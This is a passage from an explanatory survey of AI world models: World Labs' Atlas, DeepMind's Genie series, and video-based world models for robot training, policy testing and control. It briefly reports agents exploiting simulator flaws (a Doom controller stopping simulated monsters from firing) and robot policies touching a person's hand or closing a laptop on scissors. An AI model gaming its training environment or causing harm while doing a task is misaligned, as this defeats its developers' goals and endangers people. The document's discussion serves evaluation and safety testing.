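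Neither Marble nor a JEPA could detect the felt pads from a photograph. But a JEPA trained with actions, unlike Marble, predicts an outcome for the push, and the robot can check that prediction against its next camera image.

### Atlas: pictures placed in space

World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September 2026 and at first gave access only to selected partners. Like RTFM, Atlas can generate views without building a 3D scene first, and like Marble, it can output 3D when a user needs it.

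Atlas works on a sequence that can contain text, pictures (including video frames), camera positions and depth maps, which give the distance to the surface at each pixel. It adds one item at a time, as an LLM adds words, but makes each picture by diffusion. Every picture in the sequence has a position and a direction in 3D space. World Labs calls this arrangement a "spatial context".

Suppose the sequence holds three photographs of the dining room and where each was taken. If the next item is a camera position behind the chair, Atlas generates the view from there. If the user asks instead for a depth map of each photograph, Atlas reconstructs the room. A program can then place every visible point at

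$$X = o + d\,r$$

where $o$ is the camera's position, $r$ the direction through the pixel and $d$ the distance. One model can therefore do both jobs, because each job is just a different sequence.

Atlas invents the parts of a scene that its input images don't show. In one demonstration, World Labs gave it a single ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas rendered the garden accurately and invented everything around it. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. Users can also place unrelated pictures in the same space, and Atlas will invent a doorway or corridor to join them. It can output up to a minute of video at 1440p.

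World Labs also uses the word "simulate" for several things Atlas does. Given a video of an event, Atlas can show the event from a new camera position. For a simulated robot moving through a reconstructed building, it can generate what the robot's cameras and depth sensors would pick up. Neither task requires Atlas to work out the effect of a force, because the recording determines what happens in the video and the robot's path determines what comes into view in the building. World Labs goes further for robots that handle objects, saying that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation from a few recordings that captures how objects, including jointed and soft ones, move and interact. But the physics may not come from Atlas itself, since the company already had a separate engine for how objects respond, from SceniX, a robotics firm that joined it in July.

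| System | What it takes in | What it puts out | What keeps the place consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Text, pictures, video, rough 3D layouts | Splats, meshes, video | A stored list of blobs |
| RTFM | Pictures and a camera position | Video in real time | Earlier frames, tagged by position |
| Atlas | Text, pictures, video, camera positions, depth maps | Pictures, video, depth maps, splats | Pictures placed in 3D space, or an exported scene |

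### From sketch to scene

World Labs opened Atlas to everyone on 12 November 2026, along with tools for using it. Viewfinder builds a scene from up to 64 inputs. The new Chisel lays out rooms and buildings, Relight changes the lighting of a splat scene, and another tool turns splats into meshes for game engines.

The Chinese technology site ifanr tried them the next day and described the results in *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026). Its reviewer gave Chisel a childlike drawing of a house, a tree, a winding path and a smiling sun. An AI agent made a reference picture, built a plain grey 3D model with doors and windows, and corrected parts that floated or intersected. Atlas then produced the finished pictures. The agent runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, which handles the layout while Atlas handles the appearance. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means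 that the quality of a Chisel scene depends on both models.

A week before the opening, World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) had introduced a version of Atlas that runs in real time. The user moves the camera and the program streams up to 15 frames a second from a data centre. RTFM mostly filled in views between existing pictures. Atlas is much larger, had orders of magnitude more training data, and can start from one picture or a caption. World Labs admits that running it is "not cheap" compared with drawing a stored scene on the user's own computer.

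### The benchmark results

World Labs ran and published two comparisons with other models. The first tested how well generated videos follow a chosen camera path. Each trial began with one picture and one to three camera movements, and outside raters judged which of two videos followed the path better. SiliconANGLE describes the evaluation as blind. The raters preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 75% of the time, to Google's Gemini Omni Flash 81% of the time and to Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. Atlas's lead grew as the paths became more complicated.

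But Atlas received the path as exact camera positions, while the others received a description in words because they don't accept camera positions. World Labs acknowledges this and adds that better prompts might have helped some of them. Atlas's advantage still matters to a film-maker who needs a particular shot, but it is weak evidence that Atlas understands space better, because a description in words doesn't specify the path as precisely as coordinates do.

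In the second comparison, each model received several pictures with their camera positions and had to predict the 3D point behind every pixel. The error is a percentage of the true distance, so an error of 2.5% is roughly 5 cm for a chair two metres away.

| Benchmark | Atlas | Best of the five other models |
|---|---|---|
| DTU | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| KITTI | 6.00% | 6.02% |
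| NRGBD | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 7-Scenes | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| T&T | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| ScanNet | 1.24% | 1.57% |
| Average for a single model | 2.53% | 2.87% |

Atlas has the best average, which is impressive because it also generates video, while the other models specialise in reconstruction. But its lead on KITTI is too small to matter, and another model did better on T&T.

The main doubt concerns the figures for the other models, because World Labs produced those too. It says it reran all the models using the same procedure. This is reasonable, since published results often come from different set-ups, but the choice of set-up can favour one model. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* points out that every figure is the company's own and that the company released no paper, model card or code with the announcement. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the runs from what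 it published.

The choice of rivals also matters, because specialised models are improving quickly. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, 2026) reports a model that improved on the previous best accuracy in estimating camera positions by 77% on one benchmark. Atlas's average lead is about a third of a percentage point, so small differences in how World Labs ran the rivals could change the ranking. It is safer to conclude that Atlas is about as good as the best specialised models at this task.

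### Closer to AMI or to Genie?

Neither benchmark involves a push, a fall or anything else that moves an object. Within a day of the announcement, users pointed out problems with motion in a discussion that johnsutor (2026) started on the website Hacker News. One said that time seemed to stand still in the demonstrations whenever the camera moved. Another saw dominoes appear and vanish in a scene of dominoes falling. A World Labs co-founder replied to the first that Atlas can handle some motion, such as cars driving through a city made of sweets, and that the company planned to improve this.

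The co-founder placed Atlas "somewhere between renderer and simulator" and described simulators as models that predict how the world responds to actions. By that description, Atlas is mostly a renderer. The action it handles best is moving the camera, which changes the view but doesn't move the chair. A user might be able to get a picture of the chair lying on its side by asking for one in words, but the user would then be supplying the outcome that LeCun's definition requires the model to predict.

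Atlas therefore moved World Labs closer to Genie than to AMI. It generates frames, can do so in real time, and no longer needs a stored scene to stay consistent. But Genie 3 takes keyboard commands and produces only pixels, as the co-founder pointed out, while Atlas takes exact camera positions and can also output 3D. That makes Atlas the better tool for an architect or a film-maker. Genie, however, lets users change what happens in the world, for example by making it rain. The SceniX engine was a larger step than Atlas toward predicting what a robot's push will do.

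Atlas may still have learned things that would help a robot, even if, as a participant in the Hacker News discussion argued, a robot already in a room gains little from invented pictures of it. To extend a floor convincingly, Atlas must have some internal record of which surfaces are floor, and a robot could use that record directly to decide where it can go. This would be close to AMI's idea of acting on representations, except that Atlas would have learned them by generating pictures, which LeCun considers a poor way to learn.

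## Generating interactive video: Google DeepMind's Genie

Atlas and Genie both generate pictures of a place one after another, but a Genie user can also change the place. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Jack Parker-Holder, who leads research on Genie, gives the example of a ball on the floor that starts rolling when the user bumps into it. Genie produces the ball's path by generating one frame after another, without a physics engine.

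In symbols, the model draws each new frame from a range of likely ones,

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t},\, a_{1:t},\, c)$$

where $x_{1:t}$ are the frames so far, $a_{1:t}$ the user's inputs and $c$ the description of the world. It adds the new frame to the record, takes the user's next input and repeats. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview from May 2026, Parker-Holder calls Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model". A classic video generator makes a whole clip together, so the end of the clip can influence its beginning. Genie can't do that, because the user has not yet decided which way to turn.

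### Learning what the keys do

To learn this, a model needs examples of frames, actions and results. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded the actions in their racing game, but a game video from the internet shows a character jumping and not which key the player pressed. In *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (2024), Jake Bruce, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a model that infers the actions. They trained the first Genie on about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the controls.

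A network called the video tokenizer turns each frame into a grid of tokens chosen from a list of 1,024. A dynamics model then predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and an action. During training, the action comes from a latent action model, which consists of two networks. The first receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs an action. The second reconstructs the next frame from that action and the frames so far.

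The message can take only eight values, or three bits, so it can't carry a picture. The earlier frames already show the scenery, so the message is most useful for sending what they don't show, which in a platform game is mostly the player's move. After training, one value might make the character run right and another might make it jump, even in games with quite different graphics. The values have no preassigned meanings, so a new player has to try them to find out what they do. During play there is no next frame to examine, so the player chooses the value instead.

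These values play much the same role as the unobserved variable $z_t$ in LeCun's definition of a world model. This can cause problems when the main unpredictable event in a video is something a player shouldn't control, such as which way a ball bounces off a peg. The values may come to encode the bounce, and a player could then choose where the ball lands by pressing a key.

The first Genie had 11 billion parameters, but it had a memory of only 16 frames and generated about one frame a second. Google DeepMind has published much less about the later versions. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 in a blog post that outlines its design, a diffusion model that generates compressed frames one at a time. Neither the announcement of Genie 3 nor the product page for Genie 4 gives the model's size, its training data or how it learned what the controls do. The 2024 paper on the first Genie is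 therefore still the best account of how a Genie can learn from unlabelled video, but outsiders can't tell how much of its method the current version uses.

| Version | Announced | What it generates | Speed | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | Two-dimensional platform games | About 1 frame a second | Not stated |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D game-like worlds | Below real time | Usually 10 to 20 seconds |
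| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Realistic and imaginary worlds | 24 frames a second | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | The same, with sound | Real time | One or two minutes |

### What 24 frames a second requires

Genie 3 generates 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame. In that time it has to account for the latest input and anything relevant it has already shown. It runs on a cluster of Google's AI chips, so a key press must cross the network and the resulting frame must come back. The round trip can take longer than 42 milliseconds because the cluster can keep generating frames while the next input is on its way, but the user feels it as a delay.

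A minute contains 1,440 frames. Suppose that each had a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error that later frames copy, such as an extra window in a tower. The chance of getting through a minute without such an error would be

$$0.999^{1440} \approx 0.24$$

and the chance of getting through three minutes would be just over 1%. LeCun used the same calculation against LLMs, and it has the same weakness here, since a model that can still refer to the correct tower in earlier frames may put the window right. Tiny errors can add up too. If every frame misplaced the tower by a tenth of a pixel to the left or right at random, the errors would partly cancel, and after a minute the tower would typically be about four pixels out. If they all went the same way, it would have moved 144 pixels, more than a tenth of the width of the picture. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that this accumulation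 generally makes frame-by-frame generation harder than generating an entire video.

A world model's memory matters as much as its accuracy. In late 2024 the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft that generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that when a player looked straight up at the sky, a new world replaced the old one. A frame full of sky contains no information about what was on the ground. Genie 2 could remember some parts of a world that were out of view, but its users had only about 10 to 20 seconds to look around, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

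Genie 3's worlds stay "largely consistent" for several minutes, but its visual memory goes back as far as a minute. So someone who walks away from a house and returns 90 seconds later may find a different house, unless the old one came into view in between.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list the agent's small range of actions as a limitation. A user can type a request for rain or a new character, but the agent can't necessarily make these changes itself. Genie 3 also has difficulty simulating several independent agents in one place, reproducing real locations exactly, and rendering legible text that the user's description didn't supply.

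### Consistency without a stored scene

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency an "emergent capability". A news report that Human Progress reposted as *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI* explains that the researchers did not explicitly program the model to remember what it had generated. Genie 3 does not store a list of blobs as Marble does, yet in one demonstration the trees beside a Greek temple are still there when they come back into view.

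Training could produce this consistency. When the camera in a training video swings away from a house and back, the model can best predict the returning frame by using the earlier view of the house. Training therefore rewards memory, as long as the model can still access those earlier frames. Giving it that access at 24 frames a second took what Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe as significant technical breakthroughs, so the consistency also comes partly from deliberate engineering.

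Consistency alone doesn't show how Genie 3 works internally. The model might keep the trees in place by using something like a learned map of the temple, or by retrieving an old frame and adjusting the perspective.

The result is a clear counterexample to LeCun's objection to generating pixels if he meant that a video generator can't keep track of anything outside the picture. His better argument is that generating detail a decision doesn't need wastes computation, and Genie 3's consistency doesn't address that. Genie 3 generates video in real time, which is fast enough for a player, but a planner has to predict far faster. If a robot used one copy of Genie 3 to look two seconds ahead with each of 80 plans, the number that the Cosmos planner considered in each round of Meta's experiment, generating the video would take 160 seconds. LeWorldModel completed its planning in under a second, though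 on much simpler simulated tasks.

### Training agents

Google DeepMind mainly wants Genie for training agents rather than for planning, and an agent that takes in images needs images to practise on. A JEPA would need a decoder to produce them. Not every agent needs pixels, though. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned inside a "dream" made of short lists of numbers.

In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, a version of its SIMA agent built on Gemini, and tested it in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated. The company reported that SIMA 2 could orient itself, follow instructions and work towards goals in places it had never seen. Generated worlds have no built-in scoring, so a Gemini model set tasks and estimated how well SIMA 2 had done them, which allowed SIMA 2 to learn from its own attempts.

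Genie can generate a new place for each of an agent's attempts, whereas a video game repeats the same levels. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also want to create "what if" cases by typing in events, such as an obstacle that appears halfway through a task. Waymo already uses Genie to simulate rare traffic scenes. Researchers could test a finished agent for weaknesses in the same way before it does any damage.

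This kind of practice needs a lot of computing. One copy of Genie 3 would take almost two years to run a million one-minute attempts, so a training run of that size would need many copies.

Agents may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as a planner does. In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the simulation from firing. This was useless in the real game, so they made the simulation more random to counter it. If a character in Genie can sometimes slip through a wall, an agent rewarded for arriving quickly will learn to walk into walls. SIMA 2's progress inside Genie is encouraging, but a robot would have to show the same progress in a real kitchen.

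### Project Genie

Project Genie, a January 2026 prototype, offered subscribers a simpler version of Genie 3 than its testers had used. As Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) explain in *Project Genie*, the user describes a world and a character in words or uploads a picture. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, then makes a preview, which the user can change before entering the world. The user walks, rides, flies or drives through the world and can download a video of the trip. Users can also build on the prompts for one another's worlds.

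Each world lasted 60 seconds, so a session ended at about the point where Genie 3's memory would begin to run out. The announcement gives no reason for the limit. The prototype also lacked typed events, so users could not add rain, for example, during a session. Rivas and colleagues warned that worlds might ignore parts of a prompt or break the laws of physics, and that characters might respond late or be hard to control. They still presented movement and interaction as Genie's advantage over "static 3D snapshots", a description that fits World Labs' Marble.

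According to heise online, users kept asking for real places, with requests such as "take me to New York" or to see their home town. In May 2026 Google let them start from a location in Street View, its collection of street photographs, at first only in the United States. The photographs fix the starting point and Genie generates what follows, so a user who keeps exploring may move beyond the real street without noticing.

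In the same interview, Parker-Holder said that moving people, ambient sound and 4K resolution were not yet possible. Five months later, Google DeepMind announced a model with moving people and ambient sound.

### Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) presented the new version in *Genie 4* on 27 October. Google began offering it to eligible subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Hadsell and colleagues consider the simulation of people the biggest advance. Characters move more naturally, respond to their surroundings and can hold a conversation. Users can now change the world by typing while they explore it.

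Genie 4 also generates sound. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), Hang Qi, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, said that a single model predicts the sound and the picture together. The article describes a user's test that began with a mouse in a suit at a Victorian tea table. When the user typed that the mouse grew wings and flew, it took off and landed on a coffee cup while a row of porcupines walked by in the background.

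Reports differ on how long a Genie 4 session can last. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. 虎嗅网 gives the same figure but compares it with the trial version of Genie 3. That comparison makes more sense, because the 60-second limit belonged to Project Genie. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". By either figure, Genie 4 offers no more time than the "few minutes" the company had claimed for Genie 3. The extra realism and sound may have used computing power that could have allowed longer sessions, although the company hasn't said so.

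Consistency is also still imperfect. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists faults that viewers spotted in the launch videos. A second castle appears during a dragon flight, a square tower becomes round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet, although the published prompt specifies a driver without one. These are casual observations of a few clips, but the company chose those clips to show the model at its best. If Genie 4 can look back as far as Genie 3, it still had access to the square tower when it drew the round one, so the change wasn't caused by memory running out.

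Genie now uses other Gemini models, the change that matters most for the comparison with AMI Labs. Gemini Omni, Google's video generator, provides a basis for how things look and behave. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a request into steps, checks the incoming frames to see whether each step has happened, and revises the plan when the user intervenes. In 虎嗅网's example of a kitchen fire, smoke should come first, then the sprinklers, then people reacting. The team calls this combination of a language model and a diffusion model a "hybrid world model".

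This design partly supports LeCun's view, since it suggests that predicting frames was not enough to keep a long chain of events in order. But it relies on a language model for help, and LeCun says such systems cannot imagine the effects of an action.

The combination is harder to justify as a simulator for robots. In an experiment with Google's robotics team, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie 4 makes the video. In *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, Deutscher (2026) describes how an engineer could ask for footage of a robot arm soldering two car parts together, and Argon would turn the request into dozens of precise prompts. Developers could then train robots on the footage.

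A caption can state the result as well as the action. If the caption describes a robot arm joining two parts, Genie 4 will try to show them joined, whether or not the arm's movement would have joined them. One example prompt on the product page describes a robot arm dispensing liquid into a laboratory plate and "triggering tiny electric sparks". The sparks would suit a film-maker, but a robot trained on such footage might learn movements that fail on a real workbench.

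## World models for robots and cars

A developer who wants a robot to pull a tissue from a box can use a world model in three ways. The model can generate videos of the robot pulling tissues to train a separate policy. It can simulate the results of a finished policy's movements, so that the developer can count the failures before running the policy on a real robot. Or the robot can derive its movements directly from the model's predictions. According to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the veteran roboticist Martin Hebert considers a faster and cheaper route to capable robots the main benefit of world models.

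Teleoperation is a slow and expensive way to collect training data for robots. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Many current robot policies learn from such recordings. They are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build on a model already trained on pictures and text. A VLA therefore starts out having learned much about what a tissue looks like but little about how it moves when someone pulls it.

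### Making training data

NVIDIA offers DreamGen as a way to reduce teleoperation. Developers first adapt a video generator to footage of their robot. They then give it a starting picture and an instruction, such as pulling out a tissue, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task. The video contains no motor commands, so another network estimates them from pairs of frames. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains this technique, called inverse dynamics, in terms of a present observation and a future one. Finally, developers train a policy on the videos and estimated commands, as they would on recordings of a person steering the robot.

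*Cosmos Policy* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and Stanford, includes a comparison on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 policy succeeded 49.6% of the time after training on 300 demonstrations per task, and 57.6% of the time when 10,000 DreamGen examples per task were added. The gain is useful, but it took more than 30 generated examples for every original one. A policy can also learn mistakes from generated videos. If a tissue comes out of its box in the video before the gripper has closed on it, the policy will learn a movement that fails on a real box.

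NVIDIA has since extended Cosmos beyond video. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a single model for text, images, video, sound and actions. Its training data included 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). The data also included recordings of actions by people and robots, which set the model apart from an ordinary video generator.

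World Labs uses another approach, called real-to-sim-to-real. A developer photographs a real room, rebuilds it as a simulation, lets the robot practise there and then returns the robot to the real room. Atlas helps rebuild the room, and a physics engine can calculate what happens when the robot bumps into a table.

Robotics researchers already use simulators. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* says hand-built ones are still the most widely used, because learned ones are mostly not good enough yet. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. But World Labs gave no robot success rates when it announced Atlas, so it is unclear how much Atlas's more accurate rooms improve a robot's work.

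### Testing a policy on video

To compare two policies properly, a laboratory may need hundreds of attempts on real robots, with someone putting the objects back each time. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tried to replace the robot with Google's video generator, Veo 2. They adapted it to generate what a robot's four cameras would show next, given the cameras' images and the positions the robot is about to move to. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then judge whether the attempt succeeded.

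The robot was an ALOHA 2, which has two arms mounted at a table. The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran the same combinations on real robots, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real attempts. The Veo simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low.

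An example shows why the ranking is easier to get right. Suppose three policies succeed at different rates on a real robot, and in 40% of the generated videos the object melts away as the gripper closes, whichever policy is in control. Each policy's success rate in the videos would then be 60% of its real rate, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
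|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 48% |
| B | 60% | 36% |
| C | 50% | 30% |

Every prediction is at least 20 points too low, but the order of the three policies is correct. The order stays correct as long as the flaw affects all three about equally. To recover the real rates, the developer would also have to know how often objects melt, which takes real attempts to find out.

The ranking fails if the flaw affects one policy much more than the others. Say policy A grips objects by their thin edges, which the video generator handles badly, and only 40% of its successes survive. Its predicted rate drops to 32%, below B's. Choromanski and colleagues measure such errors with

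$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

where $R$ is the real success rate and the last factor is 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A and B are 0.20 apart in reality and have changed places, so each contributes 0.20. C contributes nothing, and the average is 0.13. A perfect ranking scores zero.

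The team also used an image generator to alter the scenes, then recreated the altered scenes with real props. The simulator correctly predicted that a stray soft toy would do little harm to their best policy's performance, a coloured cloth on the table would do more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would do the most. The MMRV was 0.06.

Some of the edited scenes contained hazards. Told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. A real robot, tested with props, did both things too. Finding hazards may be the best use of such a simulator, because a single alarming video is reason enough to investigate, whatever the true rate. A lack of alarming videos is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe. The generator still has trouble with small objects and sometimes makes new ones appear, and its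 eight-second videos are too short for most household jobs.

1X has similarly used its world model to choose between versions of a policy, including in situations where an earlier version had failed. It then tested the highest- and lowest-ranked versions on real robots.

Developers of self-driving cars test on video too. Wayve's GAIA-3 can regenerate a recorded drive with the car on a different path while the rest of the scene stays the same. The Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Altered recordings can mislead because real drivers would react to the change. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording and the van behind it carries on as before, the test will show a crash that a real van driver might have avoided.

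A test like this also has to run fast enough and look real enough. In November 2026 NVIDIA presented four simulators based on Cosmos 3 in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026). A Korean summary, *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), gives their speeds. The simulator for two-armed robots runs at 48 frames a second on a single chip. The driving simulator runs in real time on one chip with a single camera, but with seven cameras and lidar it runs at only 16.7 frames a second on 16 chips. It also produces worse images than the slower model NVIDIA made it from. NVIDIA cautions that separate validation is needed to determine whether the simulators are good enough for training and testing policies.

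### From a video to a movement

On 12 January, 1X (2026) described a world model that controls its household robot, NEO. The system receives a picture from NEO's camera and an instruction such as "pull tissue", and generates five seconds of video of NEO following the instruction. An inverse dynamics model then compares frames eight apart and estimates the movements that would take the robot from one to the next, and NEO carries out those movements.

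The two parts learn from different data. The video generator, which has 14 billion parameters, learned first from web video. 1X then trained it on 900 hours of video filmed from people's point of view and 70 hours of recordings from NEO, nearly all of which show it picking things up and putting them down. The inverse dynamics model learned from 400 hours of robot recordings, including random movements, which are useful because any movement shows which commands produce which change in the picture. Neither part needs demonstrations of a particular job before NEO can try it.

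1X ran 30 attempts at each of several tasks, including ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door. It says success was stable across different kinds of movement, though pouring and drawing remained difficult. NEO succeeded with the tissue 30% of the time, and 45% of the time when the system generated eight videos and NEO carried out the best one. If this test also had about 30 attempts, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

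1X compared the system only with weaker versions of itself. For example, NEO never managed to scrub a dish unless its training data included both the human video and the detailed captions that 1X had added. The results therefore show that NEO can sometimes do unfamiliar jobs, but not that it does them better than a VLA would.

The system was also slow. Generating the five seconds of video took 11 seconds, and extracting the movements took another second. NEO then carried out the movements without checking the result against a new image. If the whole box slid along with the tissue, the robot's hand would keep following the video.

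### Predicting video and action together

DreamZero, which NVIDIA researchers presented a month later, uses one network for both parts. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, express the idea as a product, here in a slightly simplified form:

$$p(o', a \mid o, c) = p(o' \mid o, c)\; p(a \mid o, o')$$

In this formula, $o$ is what the robot has seen so far, $c$ the instruction, $o'$ the coming video and $a$ the motor commands. The first factor on the right is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics. 1X trains a separate network for each, while DreamZero learns both together, which should make the commands fit the video more closely. Ye and colleagues call such systems world action models.

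DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, a public video generator with 14 billion parameters. For their main tests, Ye and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation of an AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They tested it in new places with new objects, on ten kinds of task from the training data and ten others, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. Cosmos Policy starts from a Cosmos video generator with two billion parameters. It treats a set of motor commands as another frame of the video, so the generator can produce both in the same way. Its main real-world tests used an ALOHA robot.

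| System | Robot | Tasks | Attempts | Result | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X World Model | NEO | Pulling out a tissue | Not stated | 30% success | None |
| DreamZero | AgiBot G1 | 10 familiar | 80 | 62.2% progress | 27.4% |
| DreamZero | AgiBot G1 | 10 unfamiliar | 80 | 39.5% progress | 16.3% |
| DreamZero | Franka arm | 20 unfamiliar | 40 | 22.5% success | 12.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | ALOHA | 4, including folding shirts | 101 | 93.6% progress | 88.6% |
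| Cosmos Policy | Simulated Franka arm | 24 in RoboCasa | 3,600 | 67.1% success | 66.4% |

"Progress" includes partial credit, so a robot that grips the shirt but never folds it still scores points. Ye and colleagues noticed that the rival VLAs often got credit for reaching for an object whatever the instruction was. DreamZero still leads on the Franka arm when only completed attempts are counted, but it completed just nine out of 40, against five for the best rival.

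The comparison on the AgiBot is fair in one important respect, because DreamZero's rivals trained on the same 500 hours and had already learned from thousands of hours of data from other robots. DreamZero's advantage is mostly in unfamiliar work. Its lead shrank once all the systems had trained on a particular job, leaving it about level with the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables, and clearly ahead only at packing fruit. Cosmos Policy beat π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, mainly because it was better at opening a plastic bag and putting a sweet inside. But with unfamiliar objects and positions, Cosmos Policy scored 89.3% and π0.5 scored 92.5%. Each system made only 34 attempts under those conditions, so neither result settles whether video training makes robots more adaptable.

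RoboCasa provides better evidence that prediction helps. A version of Cosmos Policy that learned only to produce movements succeeded 44.4% of the time. One that also learned to predict the camera images after each set of movements succeeded 62.5% of the time, although the robot didn't need to use the predicted images when it acted. On LIBERO, an easier set of simulated tasks, removing the extra predictions lowered the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

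DreamZero also suggests that a robot can act before the model has finished generating its video. The model originally took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement, and Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds on two of NVIDIA's fastest chips. In the last step of this work, they trained the model to produce movements while the video was still mostly noise. Progress at clearing a table was then 74%, compared with 83% for the slower version. After each set of movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't build up as they do in Genie. But most of DreamZero's failures began with a bad video, which the robot then followed.

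*EgoStudy* (2026) reports that newer models differ in whether they generate video when the robot acts. If the models can work without it, generating video may be useful mainly for training the network.

Cosmos Policy can also plan. It generates eight sets of movements, predicts the camera images that would follow each, estimates how likely each outcome is to lead to success and picks the best. This raised its score by 12.5 points on difficult versions of two tasks, but each choice took about five seconds on eight chips. Successful demonstrations contain no examples of errors such as the bag slipping out of the gripper, so to make the predictions good enough, the researchers had to train the model on 648 recorded attempts by various policies, including failures.

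### How AMI's bet differs

1X, DreamZero and Cosmos Policy each adapt a video generator, pretrained on a vast amount of footage, to a particular robot. AMI Labs wants a general model that doesn't have to generate images. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that it would learn from video, audio, lidar and the positions of robot arms, and that it could model a steelworks or a chemical plant from thousands of sensors. A video generator would be little help in a steelworks, because most of the readings are temperatures, pressures and flows.

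For robots, the contrast is smaller than it sounds. V-JEPA 2-AC also needed recordings of the type of arm it would control, and DreamZero adapted to a second two-armed robot with just 30 minutes of new recordings.

The larger difference is in what the model predicts. Ye and colleagues point out that a JEPA predicts the result of a proposed action, so the robot has to search for a good one. DreamZero saves time by producing the action directly, but it only predicts what a competent operator would do next. It doesn't take a proposed action as input, so it can't predict what would happen if the robot pulled twice as hard. It therefore doesn't meet LeCun's definition of a world model, which requires predicting the effect of an intervention. It also doesn't compare alternative plans, so if a guardrail rejected the movement, it would have no other to choose. Cosmos Policy can both produce an action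 and predict the result of a proposed one, because its training includes that prediction.

The two approaches could also merge. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world action model" over "video action model" because later versions might predict touch, force or learned representations. NVIDIA's definition of a world model required video in January 2025, but now allows the predicted state to consist of "latent features". A JEPA could therefore do the prediction in a system like DreamZero, although the system would lose the benefit of starting from an existing video generator.

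### LeCun on humanoid robots

In the same January interview, LeCun said that companies plan their humanoid robots' kung fu and dancing in advance, and that nobody knows how to make the robots clever enough to be useful. He said the robots need an enormous amount of teleoperation data for each task and cope badly when their surroundings change a little. By contrast, he said, a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours because of what they already know about the world. He did not expect a really useful household robot until there were good world models and planning.

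Later results have weakened the claim about data for each task the most. DreamZero was already some evidence against it in February. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video, without motor commands, of people doing nine unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero's progress on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) said that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

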